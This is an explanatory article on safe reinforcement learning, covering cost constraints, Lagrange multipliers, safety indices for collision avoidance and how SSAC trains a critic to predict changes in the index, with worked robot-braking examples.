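# Learning How Actions Change a Safety Index in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning

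## Safety constraints and actor-critic learning

In reinforcement learning, a program improves its behaviour by trial and error, using the results of its actions and the numerical rewards it receives. Safe reinforcement learning also requires the program to stay within limits on harm as it pursues those rewards. One family of safe methods, dating from 2021, uses a safety index, a function of the system's state that is low when the system is safe and rises as it approaches danger. A neural network learns from experience how each action changes the index, and training steers the program away from actions that raise it too far. These methods combine actor-critic learning with constrained optimisation, and were developed in response to a criticism of how earlier safe learners received information about harm.

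### States, actions and values

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent acts on an environment. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, describes a loop in which the agent picks an action, the environment responds, and the agent picks again. For a small robot crossing a room full of pillars, the state s might hold the robot's position, its velocity and its distances to the pillars, and the action a is the force its motors apply. Each action leads to a next state s' and earns a reward r(s, a), such as the progress made toward a goal. The standard model, the Markov decision process, assumes that the chances of each next state depend only on the current state and action. The state therefore has to include velocity, because a robot racing toward a pillar is more likely to hit it than a robot at rest in the same spot.

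A policy, π, is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. It usually assigns a probability to each action in each state. To compare policies, we add up their rewards over time, usually with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away is multiplied by about 0.37.

The value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards when the agent starts in s and follows its policy from there. The Q-function Q(s, a) is the same sum with the first action fixed at a. If Q is 12 for steering left and 9 for steering right, steering left now and following the policy afterwards gives 3 more in discounted reward on average. A policy's overall score, J(π), is its value averaged over the agent's possible starting states.

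### Actor-critic learning and soft actor-critic

When a robot's positions and forces are continuous, Q can't be stored in a table, so neural networks approximate it. An actor-critic method trains two kinds of network together, an actor that serves as the policy and a critic that estimates the Q-function. The critic learns from single transitions. If action a in state s gave reward r and led to s', then Q(s, a) should equal r plus γ times the value of s', and training reduces the squared difference between them. Training also shifts the actor toward actions that the critic scores higher. When actions are continuous, the gradient of the critic's output with respect to the action gives the direction.

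FAC and SSAC, two of the 2021 algorithms central to this subject, both build on soft actor-critic, which first appeared in *Soft Actor-Critic* (January 2018). The later work follows the version that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) gave in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*.

The first is the replay buffer, a store of past transitions. The agent acts, saves each transition (s, a, r, s') in the buffer, and trains on random batches from it, so each transition can be used in many updates. Older policy gradient methods such as TRPO and PPO need fresh samples for nearly every update, and these are slow to collect on a physical robot. With the buffer, Haarnoja and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to walk in about two hours of real time, or 160,000 steps.

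Soft actor-critic also adds an entropy term to the reward. Entropy measures how spread out the policy's choices are, and the agent maximises the expected sum of

r(s, a) + α · (entropy of the policy in s),

where α, the temperature, sets how much randomness is worth relative to reward. In states where several actions look equally good, the policy keeps trying all of them. The actor's loss, the quantity that its training reduces, is the average of α log π(a|s) − Q(s, a). Safe variants add a further term to this loss.

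Soft actor-critic has two more features that recur in its safe variants. It trains two Q-networks and uses the smaller output, because a single critic tends to overestimate the value of actions. It also computes the critic's training targets from a slowly updated copy of the network. The method was still in use in May 2026, when Zhang, Yang and colleagues built their safe learner on it in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*.

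### Costs, limits and the Lagrange multiplier

Reward alone gives no firm place to safety. A designer can subtract points for collisions, but has to guess how many, and a robot that gains enough by cutting corners will accept the loss. The constrained Markov decision process, which Eitan Altman set out in 1999, keeps the two apart. Alongside the reward there is a cost c(s, a), and the task, as Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, state it, is to

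maximise J(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_c(π) is the expected discounted sum of costs and d is the limit. A second critic can estimate these sums in the same way that the first estimates rewards. Such a cost critic predicts the discounted sum of future safety costs under the current policy.

The usual way to handle the limit is a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ ≥ 0 that charges the agent for cost. The agent maximises J(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), while λ rises whenever cost exceeds the limit and falls whenever cost is below it. The update is

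λ ← λ + (step size) × (J_c(π) − d),

with λ never dropping below zero.

Suppose, for example, that a robot chooses only a speed x, earns a reward of 8x − x², incurs a cost of x, and must keep the cost at or below 2. Without the limit, its best speed is 4. With the multiplier λ, it maximises 8x − x² − λ(x − 2), and its best speed becomes 4 − λ/2. If λ starts at 0 and the step size is 1, the speed is initially 4, which is 2 over the limit, so λ rises to 2. The speed then drops to 3, λ rises to 3, and the speed drops to 2.5. The values converge to λ = 4 and x = 2. At that point, a small increase in speed would add reward at a rate of 4 per unit, and the penalty would grow at the same rate. This is why Kushwaha and colleagues describe the multiplier as the price of violating the constraint.

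With a step size of 4 in the same example, λ jumps from 0 to 8 and back to 0, while the speed alternates between 4 and 0 forever. Milder oscillations occur in real training, and Zhang and colleagues attribute them to the multiplier lagging behind the policy. Soft actor-critic also contains such a multiplier. Haarnoja and colleagues set a minimum for the policy's average entropy and tuned the temperature α, which penalizes the policy for falling below that minimum.

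The approach is appealing partly because it needs little new machinery. Rewards and costs both add up over time, so when they share a discount factor, penalizing total cost with weight λ is the same as training on the single reward r − λc. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give this as a reason why limits on expected total cost are popular.

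### Average limits and state-wise limits

Because J_c(π) is an average, it can meet the limit even when the expected cost from some start states exceeds it. Suppose the limit is 10 and the robot starts in one of two states with equal probability. The expected total cost is 0 from the first state and 20 from the second. The average is exactly 10, so the policy satisfies the constraint. The excess in the multiplier update is zero and the multiplier stops rising, even though the expected cost from the second state is twice the limit. A state-wise constraint applies the limit to each state separately, so the policy satisfies it in the first start state but violates it in the second.

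Ordinary training produces this pattern too. In *Feasible Actor-Critic*, which introduced FAC, Ma, Guan and colleagues (2021) trained agents in Safety Gym, where a simulated robot collects bonuses in an arena with obstacles. They set the limit on discounted cost at 10, which corresponds to dangerous actions in 10% of steps. For a standard method with one scalar multiplier, they plotted the estimated costs of a batch of individual states. The distribution peaked near 10, as the average constraint requires, and about half the states were above it. In a driving task called Car-Goal, another scalar method, PPO-Lagrangian, met the limit on average with a rate of 9.8%, but 47 of its 100 test episodes exceeded 10%. FAC, which imposes the limit on each state, had 8 such episodes but a lower return (7.5 against 11.0). The episode counts don't distinguish bad starting states from chance, since two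 runs from the same state can differ. The plot over states separates the two better, though it depends on a learned critic's estimates.

No policy can satisfy a state-wise limit everywhere. Ma and colleagues illustrate this with emergency braking. A car that can decelerate at 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop from 20 m/s, so if an obstacle is 30 metres ahead, a collision is certain whatever the driver does. Such a state is inevitably unsafe, and FAC's constraint covers only start states from which some policy can stay within the limit.

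"State-wise" safety constraints differ in strictness. FAC limits the expected total future cost from each state. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) defines a stricter constraint, under which the cost of every transition must stay below a threshold. Its example is a robot that may let go of a glass only when the glass stands on a stable surface, since many careful releases do not make up for one that breaks the glass.

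A single multiplier suits none of these versions well because it gives the safety constraint the same weight in every state. Zhang and colleagues report that the resulting policy is usually too cautious where there is no danger and still unsafe near hazards. FAC therefore replaced the number λ with a multiplier network that outputs a separate value for each state.

### The trouble with a cost of 0 or 1

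If the cost limit is zero, the average and state-wise limits are equivalent for every start state that occurs with positive probability, because costs are never negative and can average zero only if the expected cost from each of those states is zero. But in practice the agent then has to learn the constraint from the costs it is trying to eliminate, which become rarer as it learns to avoid them.

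The usual safety cost is 1 when the agent hits an obstacle and 0 otherwise. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, call this a pulse signal and object that it penalises the agent only after the dangerous action. If a robot is heading for a pillar too fast to stop, the step at which it should have braked has a cost of 0, as does every later step until the collision. The problem is worse in one experimental setting in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL* (2026), where each unsafe run has a single label, given when a safety monitor stops it, that does not identify the earlier actions responsible.

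A cost critic's prediction can rise well before contact occurs. With a discount factor of 0.99, a contact that is certain to happen in 20 steps adds about 0.82 to the predicted cost. But the critic can learn this only from runs that ended in contact, and it needs many of them.

Once the policy avoids the pillars, every new transition has a cost of 0. Older collisions drop out of the finite replay buffer, leaving the critic to train on data without collisions. Its estimates near the pillars can then drift, while the reward keeps pulling the policy toward shorter paths that pass closer to them. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) had described this cycle for deep Q-networks, an earlier kind of learner with a critic and no separate actor. Even on toy problems, the agents kept returning to catastrophes they had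 already learned to avoid. Large penalties did not help, because a penalty disappears along with the transitions that carry it. The paper's remedy was to keep danger states permanently in a separate store and train a second network on them to predict imminent catastrophe.

So forgetting can be avoided with a 0/1 cost if collisions stay in the training data. The standard constrained methods of 2021 did not ensure this. When Ma and colleagues set the limit to zero for several of these methods in Safety Gym, all of them settled at a small but positive rate of violations. This result is consistent with forgetting but does not show that forgetting was the cause. Some of the methods are variants of TRPO and PPO that keep no long-term buffer, so they are especially prone to forgetting.

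A larger multiplier cannot make up for information the cost model lacks. An appendix to *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) proves this with an example that has two actions, one safe and one unsafe, and a cost model whose data never included the unsafe event. The model predicts a cost of 0 for both actions. Real violations increase the multiplier without bound, but it multiplies a predicted cost difference of zero, so it never pushes the policy toward the safe action.

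Researchers are still studying this problem for settings where collisions are too damaging to collect as data. In *Model-Based Proactive Cost Generation for Learning Safe Policies Offline*, Xue, Yuan and colleagues (2026) study learning from recorded data with few or no violations, such as logs from a robot whose operators stop it just before it would crash. Existing methods treat the last recorded states like any other safe state, even though momentum would have carried the robot into the obstacle. To supply the missing violations, Xue and colleagues use a language model to write a cautious cost function from a verbal description of the hazard, and a learned simulator to generate runs that violate it.

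SSAC, an algorithm that Ma, Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, changes the signal by penalising actions that raise a safety index too far, before any contact occurs. The index has a value in every state, so even a step near a pillar without a collision shows whether the last action increased the danger. The agent therefore continues to receive this information after collisions have stopped.

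## What a safety index requires of the next action

For a robot that must not hit anything, the safety rule is usually a minimum distance. If d is the distance to an obstacle and d_min is the smallest distance the rule permits, the original index is

φ0 = d_min − d.

φ0 is negative while the robot is far enough from an obstacle and positive once it is too close. With several obstacles, φ0 is the largest of their individual values. Unlike a cost of 0 or 1, φ0 changes gradually as the robot approaches an obstacle, but it works poorly as the safety index φ when the robot's actions are forces.

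### Why distance alone is not enough

For example, suppose a robot is heading straight for a pillar 1 m away at 1 m/s, with d_min = 0.3 m, so φ0 = −0.7. Every 0.1 s it chooses a braking deceleration a, in m/s², and holds it until the next step. If the robot does not brake, it is 0.9 m from the pillar one step later, and φ0 = −0.60. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it is 0.91 m away, and φ0 = −0.61. The two actions differ by only 0.01 in φ0 because braking over a step of length Δt adds just ½·a·Δt² to the distance. Braking mainly reduces the speed, here to 0.8 m/s, and φ0 does not include speed.

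*Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree* (2019) defines the relative degree of a function as the number of times one must differentiate it before the control input appears. Let ḋ be the rate of change of the distance, which is negative during an approach. The rate of change of φ0 is −ḋ, a speed. Acceleration appears only after a second differentiation, so φ0 has relative degree two. A limit on the rate of change of φ0 therefore does not constrain the acceleration, as *Real-time Safety Index Adaptation for Parameter-varying Systems via Determinant Gradient Ascend* (2024) points out.

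In discrete time, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) count steps instead of derivatives in *Model Predictive Control for Safety-Critical Systems Using Taylor's Theorem with Lagrange Remainder*, and note that the count can depend on how one discretises the equations of motion. The simple Euler scheme updates distance using only the current speed, so braking has no effect on distance until the second step. In the exact calculation above, braking changes the distance in the first step, but only by 0.005 m for each m/s² of braking.

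A rule that required only that φ0 be at or below zero at the next step would therefore take effect too late. At 0.4 m from the pillar and moving at 1 m/s, the robot could coast, since it would arrive at exactly 0.3 m. It would then need to brake at 20 m/s² to satisfy the rule again. If it can brake at only 2 m/s², it needs 0.25 m to stop and should have started braking at 0.55 m. At 1 m/s, every state between 0.3 and 0.55 m is inevitably unsafe even though φ0 is negative there.

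Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026) show the same dependence on speed in a race-track example in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*. The largest safe set they computed for a simulated car shrinks away from the edges of the track as the car's speed rises.

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021) tried φ0 as the index anyway in *Joint Synthesis of Safety Certificate and Safe Control Policy*, the paper that introduced FAC-SIS. In Safety Gym, FAC with φ0 had the worst safety record of the methods they compared. They conclude that these tasks contain many inevitably unsafe states, which may be right. Another possible explanation is that φ0 hardly differs between a good action and a bad one, which leaves a network little to learn from.

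### Adding speed to the index

The usual remedy comes from the safe set algorithm, which Changliu Liu and Masayoshi Tomizuka published in 2014. It adds time derivatives of φ0 to the index:

φ = φ0 + k1·φ̇0 + k2·φ̈0 + …,

where each dot stands for one differentiation with respect to time. The sum needs enough terms for the control input to appear in the first derivative of φ. When the action is a force and the rule concerns distance, one extra term is enough, and the index becomes d_min − d − k·ḋ.

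The coefficients must be chosen so that all roots of 1 + k1·s + k2·s² + … = 0 are negative real numbers, a condition that Liu (2017), in *Designing Robot Behavior in Human-Robot Interactions*, restates from the original work. With a single derivative, the root is −1/k, so any positive k works. If the controller holds φ at exactly zero, then φ̇0 = −φ0/k, and the gap between d and d_min shrinks exponentially but never reaches zero. With k = 1 s, a gap of 0.7 m falls to 0.26 m after one second and 0.09 m after two. Complex roots would make φ0 oscillate around zero, so the robot would break the distance rule even with φ held at zero.

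SSAC and FAC-SIS use a reshaped version for collisions, which Zhao, He and Liu (2021), in *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning*, introduced:

φ = σ + d_min^n − d^n − k·ḋ.

The difference d_min^n − d^n is positive exactly when d_min − d is, so the underlying safety rule stays the same. The parameters are easiest to understand through the closing speed, −ḋ, at which φ = 0. This speed is (d^n − d_min^n − σ)/k, and any faster approach makes the index positive. For the robot and pillar, with σ = 0.04, n = 2 and k = 1, the limit is 3.87 m/s at a distance of 2 m, 0.87 m/s at 1 m, and 0.12 m/s at 0.5 m.

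Doubling k halves all these speeds, because k sets the weight of speed relative to distance. It also makes braking more effective at lowering the index. The exponent n controls how the permitted speed varies with distance. With n = 1 the three speeds would be 1.66, 0.66 and 0.16 m/s, so the larger exponent allows more speed far from the pillar and less close to it. The safety margin σ increases the distance at which φ = 0 for a robot at rest from 0.3 m to 0.36 m from the pillar.

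Liu's version uses n = 2 and a margin with two parts, one for the sampling interval and one for errors in predicting how a nearby person will move. In a simulated encounter between a vehicle and a person, Liu compared a fixed margin with one that shrank as the vehicle learned to predict the person's motion. Both margins kept the vehicle beyond the minimum distance from the person, but the adaptive one was so large at first that the vehicle waited about 50 time steps before accelerating.

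At 1 m and 1 m/s, the robot's index is

φ = 0.04 + 0.09 − 1 + 1 = 0.13.

This value is positive even though the robot has broken no rule and could stop 0.75 m from the pillar by braking at 2 m/s². A positive φ is a warning, and with these parameters it comes early. φ is also far more sensitive to the action than φ0, since each extra m/s² of braking lowers the next value of φ by about 0.109, compared with 0.005 for φ0.

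### The safe action condition

In its original form, the safe set algorithm is a filter between a controller and the robot. While φ is negative, it passes on the controller's command unchanged. When φ is zero or positive, it picks the command closest to the original that makes φ fall at a rate of at least η. For the robot and pillar, the rate of change of φ is 2·d·(closing speed) − k·a, which is initially 2 − a. With η = 0, the filter would raise a braking command of 0.5 m/s² to 2 m/s² and leave a command of 3 m/s² unchanged.

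Learning algorithms work in time steps, so they use a discrete version, the safe action condition:

φ(s') ≤ max{φ(s) − η, 0}.

If φ(s) is above η, the index must fall by at least η in the next step. If φ(s) is at or below η, the next value must not be above zero. With η = 0, a positive index must not rise and a non-positive index must not become positive. The actions that satisfy this condition in a given state form its safe action set, which Ma and colleagues call the control safe set in their paper on SSAC. They write the condition with a strict < sign, but use ≤ when they state the optimisation problem.

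The table applies the condition to the robot and pillar with η = 0.

| Closing speed now | φ now | Braking a | Next distance | Next speed | Next φ | Highest φ allowed | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s | 0.13 | 0 | 0.900 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.320 | 0.13 | broken by 0.190 |
| 1 m/s | 0.13 | 1 | 0.905 m | 0.9 m/s | 0.211 | 0.13 | broken by 0.081 |
| 1 m/s | 0.13 | 2 | 0.910 m | 0.8 m/s | 0.102 | 0.13 | met by 0.028 |
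| 0.5 m/s | −0.37 | 0 | 0.950 m | 0.5 m/s | −0.273 | 0 | met by 0.273 |

At 1 m/s the limit is a ≈ 1.74, so the safe action set contains every braking level at or above that limit. At 0.5 m/s the robot can coast, or even accelerate toward the pillar at up to about 2.49 m/s² for one step.

The discrete limit of 1.74 is lower than the 2 m/s² that the continuous filter requires, because the discrete condition compares φ only at the start and end of a step. With a = 1.74, φ rises by about 0.006 in the middle of the step and then returns to 0.13. This rise is tiny here, but it grows with the length of the step. Wang and colleagues advise treating safety between time steps as a separate problem.

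The choice of η matters most when the robot starts with a positive index. Suppose η = 0 and the robot always brakes just enough to hold φ at 0.13. Its closing speed then equals d² at every step, and its distance after t seconds is close to 1/(1 + t). After about 2.3 seconds it is 0.3 m from the pillar and still approaching at 0.09 m/s, so it is about to break the distance rule even though every action satisfied the condition. With η = 0.05, the index would have to reach zero within three steps, and the first step would require braking of at least 2.20 m/s².

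A robot that starts with φ ≤ 0 does not have this problem. As long as it meets the condition, φ stays at or below zero. During an approach, φ ≤ 0 requires d² to be at least 0.13, or a distance of at least 0.36 m. However, φ can also be negative inside the forbidden zone if the robot is moving away fast enough. For example, φ = −0.11 when the robot is at 0.2 m and retreating at 0.2 m/s. The guarantee of forward invariance therefore covers the states where φ and φ0 are both at or below zero, and it assumes that a safe action always exists.

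If the system starts outside this set, a separate procedure in *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2024) brings it into the set in finite time.

### Comparison with control barrier functions

Control barrier functions are a closely related tool with the opposite sign convention: a barrier function h is zero or positive in safe states. In discrete time, as *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines it, every safe state must have an action for which

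h(s') ≥ (1 − γ)·h(s), with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

Setting h = −φ makes the two conditions comparable. With γ = 1, the barrier condition requires only that the next state be safe, as the safe action condition does when φ is at or below zero. With a smaller γ, the system may use at most a fraction γ of its current margin in each step. At 0.5 m/s the robot has h = 0.37, so γ = 0.2 requires the next h to be at least 0.296. Coasting gives only 0.273, so the robot would have to brake at about 0.21 m/s², although it is still a metre from the pillar.

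Liu and colleagues note that a system can violate a barrier condition and still stay safe. But the stricter condition slows the system's approach before it gets near the boundary. Wei and Liu (2019), in *Safe Control Algorithms Using Energy Functions*, compared the barrier method with the safe set algorithm on simulated systems that included a unicycle and two robot arms. The safe set algorithm stepped in less often than the barrier method but reacted more sharply. A hybrid of the two performed best in most of their tests.

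To check any of these conditions before acting, a controller must predict the safety index of the next state. For the robot and pillar, simple arithmetic is enough. The original safe set algorithm calculates the index from the robot's equations of motion, and the method of Zhao and colleagues tries candidate actions in a simulator. SSAC has neither the equations nor a simulator, so it must learn to predict the index from recorded transitions.

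## Training a critic to predict the change in the index

SSAC has the formula for φ but not the next state. Ma and colleagues therefore train an index-change critic, a network Q_c(s, a), to predict

φ(s') − max{φ(s) − η, 0}

from the current state and a proposed action. A positive output means that the action would break the safe action condition.

For the robot that is 1 m from a pillar and approaching at 1 m/s, the equations of motion with η = 0 give a value very close to 0.19 − 0.109a when it brakes at a m/s². The critic has to learn the same line from recorded transitions.

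### From one transition to one update

After each step the agent saves the transition in the replay buffer. By then the robot has measured both states, so simple arithmetic gives the correct answer for the action it took. This answer is the label, y = φ(s') − max{φ(s) − η, 0}. Training draws a batch of 256 transitions and reduces the average of

½ · (Q_c(s, a) − y)².

For each transition, the gradient with respect to the network's weights is the prediction error, Q_c(s, a) − y, times the sensitivity of the prediction to each weight.

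Suppose the robot brakes at 1 m/s², which raises φ from 0.13 to 0.211, so the label is 0.081. For simplicity, let the critic in this state be a straight line, b − m·a, with b = 0.10 and m = 0.07. It predicts 0.03, which is 0.051 too low. The gradient is −0.051 for b and +0.051 for m. A gradient descent step with a learning rate of 0.1 changes b to about 0.105 and m to about 0.065, which raises the prediction to 0.040.

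The prediction has improved, but m is now further from its correct value of 0.109. The critic can't learn how the index depends on the action from a single action. Transitions from the same state with a = 0 and a = 2 have labels of 0.190 and −0.028, and the only line through both has m = 0.109. A real robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, so the network has to combine transitions from similar states. SSAC's critic has two hidden layers of 256 units, and its buffer holds 500,000 transitions.

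### A Q-function with a discount of zero

Ma and colleagues describe Q_c as a Q-function whose discount factor is zero. An ordinary cost critic with discount γ_c has the training target

c(s, a) + γ_c · Q_c(s', a'),

where a' is the policy's next action. The second term is an estimate by the critic itself, and learning from one's own estimates in this way is called bootstrapping. With γ_c = 0 this term disappears. If c is the label y, what remains is ordinary supervised regression, and a programmer can get it from existing reinforcement learning code by changing one constant.

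*FAITH* (2026) trains a safety critic with a positive discount. It needs an additional actor to supply a' and a slowly updated copy of the critic to evaluate a'. SSAC's labels need neither, and they stay fixed while the network changes. SSAC's pseudocode still maintains a slowly updated copy of Q_c, probably carried over from soft actor-critic, but none of the paper's losses use it.

The label doesn't depend on the policy either, although Ma and colleagues write the function as q_c^π. The environment determines s' from the state and action, so a transition collected early in training is as valid as one collected late. The policy does affect which states and actions enter the buffer, and therefore where the critic becomes accurate. Because the critic predicts only one step ahead, the index alone must account for danger further in the future.

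Equation 11 of the SSAC paper has a misprint. It defines the cost as φ(s) − max{φ(s) − η, 0}, with the current state in both terms. This equals the smaller of φ(s) and η, whatever the action. With SSAC's setting of η = 0, the cost is never positive, so a critic trained on it would classify every action as safe. Equation 12, the training loss, has φ(s') as the first term, which is clearly what Ma and colleagues intend. The pseudocode refers to equation 11, so a literal implementation would use the wrong cost.

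### What the robot must measure

Computing the label for the collision index requires d and ḋ both before and after the step. Ma and colleagues argue that this adds no new requirement, because observations without these values would not satisfy the Markov assumption anyway. In their driving task, the observations include the position, heading and speed of the car and of the vehicles around it. Ma and colleagues note in the FAC-SIS paper that the simulated lidar, speedometer and magnetometer in Safety Gym are enough to compute d and ḋ. A robot that can't measure how fast a moving obstacle approaches can't compute the label, and they leave such cases aside.

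Measurement accuracy also matters, because with k = 1, an error of 0.05 m/s in the measured closing speed shifts φ by 0.05, about as much as 0.5 m/s² of braking does.

### Comparison with learning a model of the dynamics

The obvious alternative is to learn the equations of motion, predict s', and put the prediction into the formula for φ. Zhao, He and Liu (2022), in *Probabilistic Safeguard for Reinforcement Learning Using Safety Index Guided Gaussian Process Models*, do this with a Gaussian process, a regression method that returns a standard deviation along with each prediction. An action passes their test if

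φ(predicted s') + L · β · (standard deviation) < max{φ(s) − η, 0}.

Here β times the standard deviation bounds the error in the predicted state with a chosen probability, and L is the maximum rate at which φ can change with the state. The test therefore uses a pessimistic value of the next index, and SSAC's critic does not provide such a value.

This guarantee requires a lot of data from across the state space. For a two-jointed robot arm with four state variables and two action variables, Zhao and colleagues covered the state space with a grid and searched for a suitable action at each point. They needed 2,516 transitions at a confidence level of 99%. The number of grid points grows quickly as state variables are added, and *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (Zhou, Zhang and Luo, 2025) reports that the computation for exact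 Gaussian processes grows with the cube of the number of data points. For Safety Gym, Zhao and colleagues used an approximation called a deep Gaussian process, which cut violations to about 1% of those of an unprotected learner, but the guarantee no longer held. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a method by Brunke and Zhou that keeps error bars and avoids the cubic growth by applying Bayesian linear regression to the unknown terms in a barrier condition.

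SSAC's critic outputs one number however many state variables there are, and it learns from the states the policy visits. It doesn't have to predict parts of the next state that have no effect on φ. Its input is still the full state and action, though, so having a single output simplifies learning less than it might seem to. A dynamics model is also easier to reuse, because it still works if the designer changes d_min or k, while the critic needs new labels and more training.

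Ma and colleagues assert in the FAC-SIS paper that learning a model is much harder than learning a policy, but they don't test this. He, Shi and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test in *Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints*. They simulated a car among four obstacles and compared two safety filters, one based on a learned model and the other on a critic that takes the state and action as inputs. From 141 starting states, a controller that simply headed for the goal stayed safe in 58% of runs with no filter, 79% with the model-based filter and 100% with the critic-based one. A reinforcement learning policy trained without a safety term stayed safe in 71%, 79% and 96% of runs, respectively.

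He and colleagues think that errors in the model and in the barrier function learned from it probably compounded. That is plausible, but the model's mean squared error was only about 0.0002. They also computed the model-based barrier over just 20 steps, or one second of driving, which may explain part of the gap. The direct critic in this test was also bootstrapped and looked many steps ahead. He and colleagues describe a version much closer to SSAC's, which computes labels from a known barrier function and fits them by plain regression, but they didn't test it because they thought it unrealistic to know a barrier function for this car without a model.

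Another argument for the direct route applies when the learner needs to know how safety changes with the action. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) tried two critics on a simulated four-legged robot. One evaluated the next state and was combined with a differentiable simulator, and the other evaluated the state and action. If the simulator differs from the real robot, the slope calculated through it is biased, and a correction to the action can point the wrong way. The state-action critic learns from observed outcomes, and they found that it generalised better when conditions changed. Their critics predict whether the robot will stay up over many steps, but the same argument about slopes applies to a one-step index.

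### Average outcomes and bad outcomes

Ma and colleagues assume deterministic dynamics, so each state and action has only one possible label. But a robot on a real floor can respond differently to the same command, and traffic can seem random when a car can't detect other drivers' intentions. In such cases, a critic trained with a squared loss learns the mean of the possible labels for each state and action.

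Suppose the robot's actual braking is normally distributed around the commanded level with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². At a command of 1.74 m/s² the mean label is zero, so even a perfectly trained critic passes the action, although half the outcomes break the condition. At 2 m/s² about 30% still do, and the robot would have to command about 2.6 m/s² to bring this down to 5%. Rare failures are even easier to miss. If the wheels slide on one step in 20, and the robot doesn't slow at all on those steps, a command of 2 m/s² has a mean label of −0.017, which looks safe, although φ rises by 0.19 each time the wheels slide.

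Quantile regression addresses this by changing the loss. To learn the level that 95% of outcomes stay below, the loss weights errors by 0.95 when the prediction is too low and by 0.05 when it is too high. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) uses a quantile critic to estimate, for instance, the worst 10% of outcomes, and *Predictive Safety Curricula for Robust Legged Locomotion* (2026) obtains both the mean and the upper tail from one network. Both critics predict outcomes over many steps. Quantile regression would be simpler in SSAC, because its labels contain no bootstrapped estimates whose distribution the network would also have to learn.

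An ensemble, a set of networks trained from different random starting weights, addresses a different problem, the lack of data. The networks' predictions tend to differ where transitions are scarce but converge on the same mean where data is plentiful, however variable the outcomes are. *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2025) therefore uses an ensemble in which each network also estimates the randomness of the outcome. Ju and colleagues average only the most pessimistic predictions from their ensemble, and in their tests this average dropped before the robot fell.

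### Actions missing from the buffer

Once the policy has learned to brake, the buffer may contain only braking levels between, say, 1.8 and 2.5 m/s² for states like the robot's. There is then no data to correct the critic's prediction for coasting. In this example the true function is almost a straight line, so extrapolation might do no harm. But a car that skids under hard braking or steering responds quite differently to actions outside the range it has tried. Training also pushes the policy towards such errors, because it favours actions that earn a high reward and look safe, even if they aren't. Online training corrects the mistake when the robot tries the action, which may cause a violation, but training on recorded data alone never corrects it.

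Ju and colleagues store safe and unsafe transitions in separate buffers and draw a fixed share of every batch from each, so that their critic doesn't forget old failures. SSAC has a single buffer. Its critic depends less on recorded failures than a 0/1 cost critic does, but it still needs varied actions.

The actor follows the slope of the critic's prediction, which can be wrong even where the data are dense and the prediction is accurate. Suppose the critic's output differs from the true line by 0.005·sin(50a). The error never exceeds 0.005, which is negligible, but the slope swings between −0.359 and +0.141 instead of staying near −0.109. Where the slope is positive, the critic predicts that braking harder makes things worse. Ju and colleagues penalise steep gradients with respect to the critic's inputs, which discourages such ripples.

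### A margin for the critic's errors

If the critic's error is never more than ε, the true value is at most Q_c(s, a) + ε. Requiring

Q_c(s, a) ≤ −ε

therefore guarantees that the action satisfies the condition. With ε = 0.02 and a critic that happens to be exact, the robot's minimum braking rises from 1.74 to about 1.93 m/s². If the critic reads 0.02 too high in this state, the minimum is 2.11 m/s². A robot that can brake at only 2 m/s² would then have no action that passes, although braking at 1.74 m/s² is enough.

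Without a margin (η = 0), errors can accumulate. An action with Q_c = 0 may actually raise φ by ε, and the next action can add another ε. At ten steps per second, an error of 0.02 per step could raise φ by 0.2 in one second.

A positive η prevents this without ruling out every action. Suppose η is at least 2ε and any action with Q_c ≤ ε is accepted. If the index is valid for this η, some action has a true value of zero or less, so the critic's output for it is at most ε and it is accepted. Every accepted action has a true value of at most 2ε. So if φ(s) is at most 2ε, max{φ(s) − η, 0} is zero and φ(s') is also at most 2ε. With ε = 0.02, an index that starts at or below 0.04 never exceeds it. The safety margin σ is also 0.04, so an approaching robot with φ ≤ 0.04 is still at least 0.3 m from the pillar.

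He and colleagues prove a similar result for barrier functions that must shrink to at most a fraction β of their value at each step. They relax the test on actions to (1 + β)ε/(1 − β) and tighten the limit on states by 2βε/(1 − β). With ε = 0.02, these values are 0.06 and 0.04 for β = 0.5, and 0.38 and 0.36 for β = 0.9. Tightening the limit by 0.36 could leave very little of the state space.

All of this requires a value for ε that holds for every state and action, so a low average training error isn't enough. In a version of their car experiment that learned from an expert controller, He and colleagues checked their conditions at all the training samples and found that ε = 0.083 covered them. They then used a statistical bound to extend this result to other states with high confidence.

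Conformal prediction can estimate the margin from the critic's past errors. Zhou and colleagues apply it directly to a one-step barrier condition. They compare each prediction with what happened, sort the absolute errors, and use a high quantile as the margin. With 99 past errors and a permitted failure rate of 5%, the margin is the 95th smallest error. The method works with any predictor, so it could be applied to Q_c. In a simulation with an unmodelled disturbance and random noise, a robot with an ordinary barrier filter hit the obstacle. Zhou and colleagues report no collisions with the conformal margin in ten learning runs of 50 episodes each, for any of three kinds of model.

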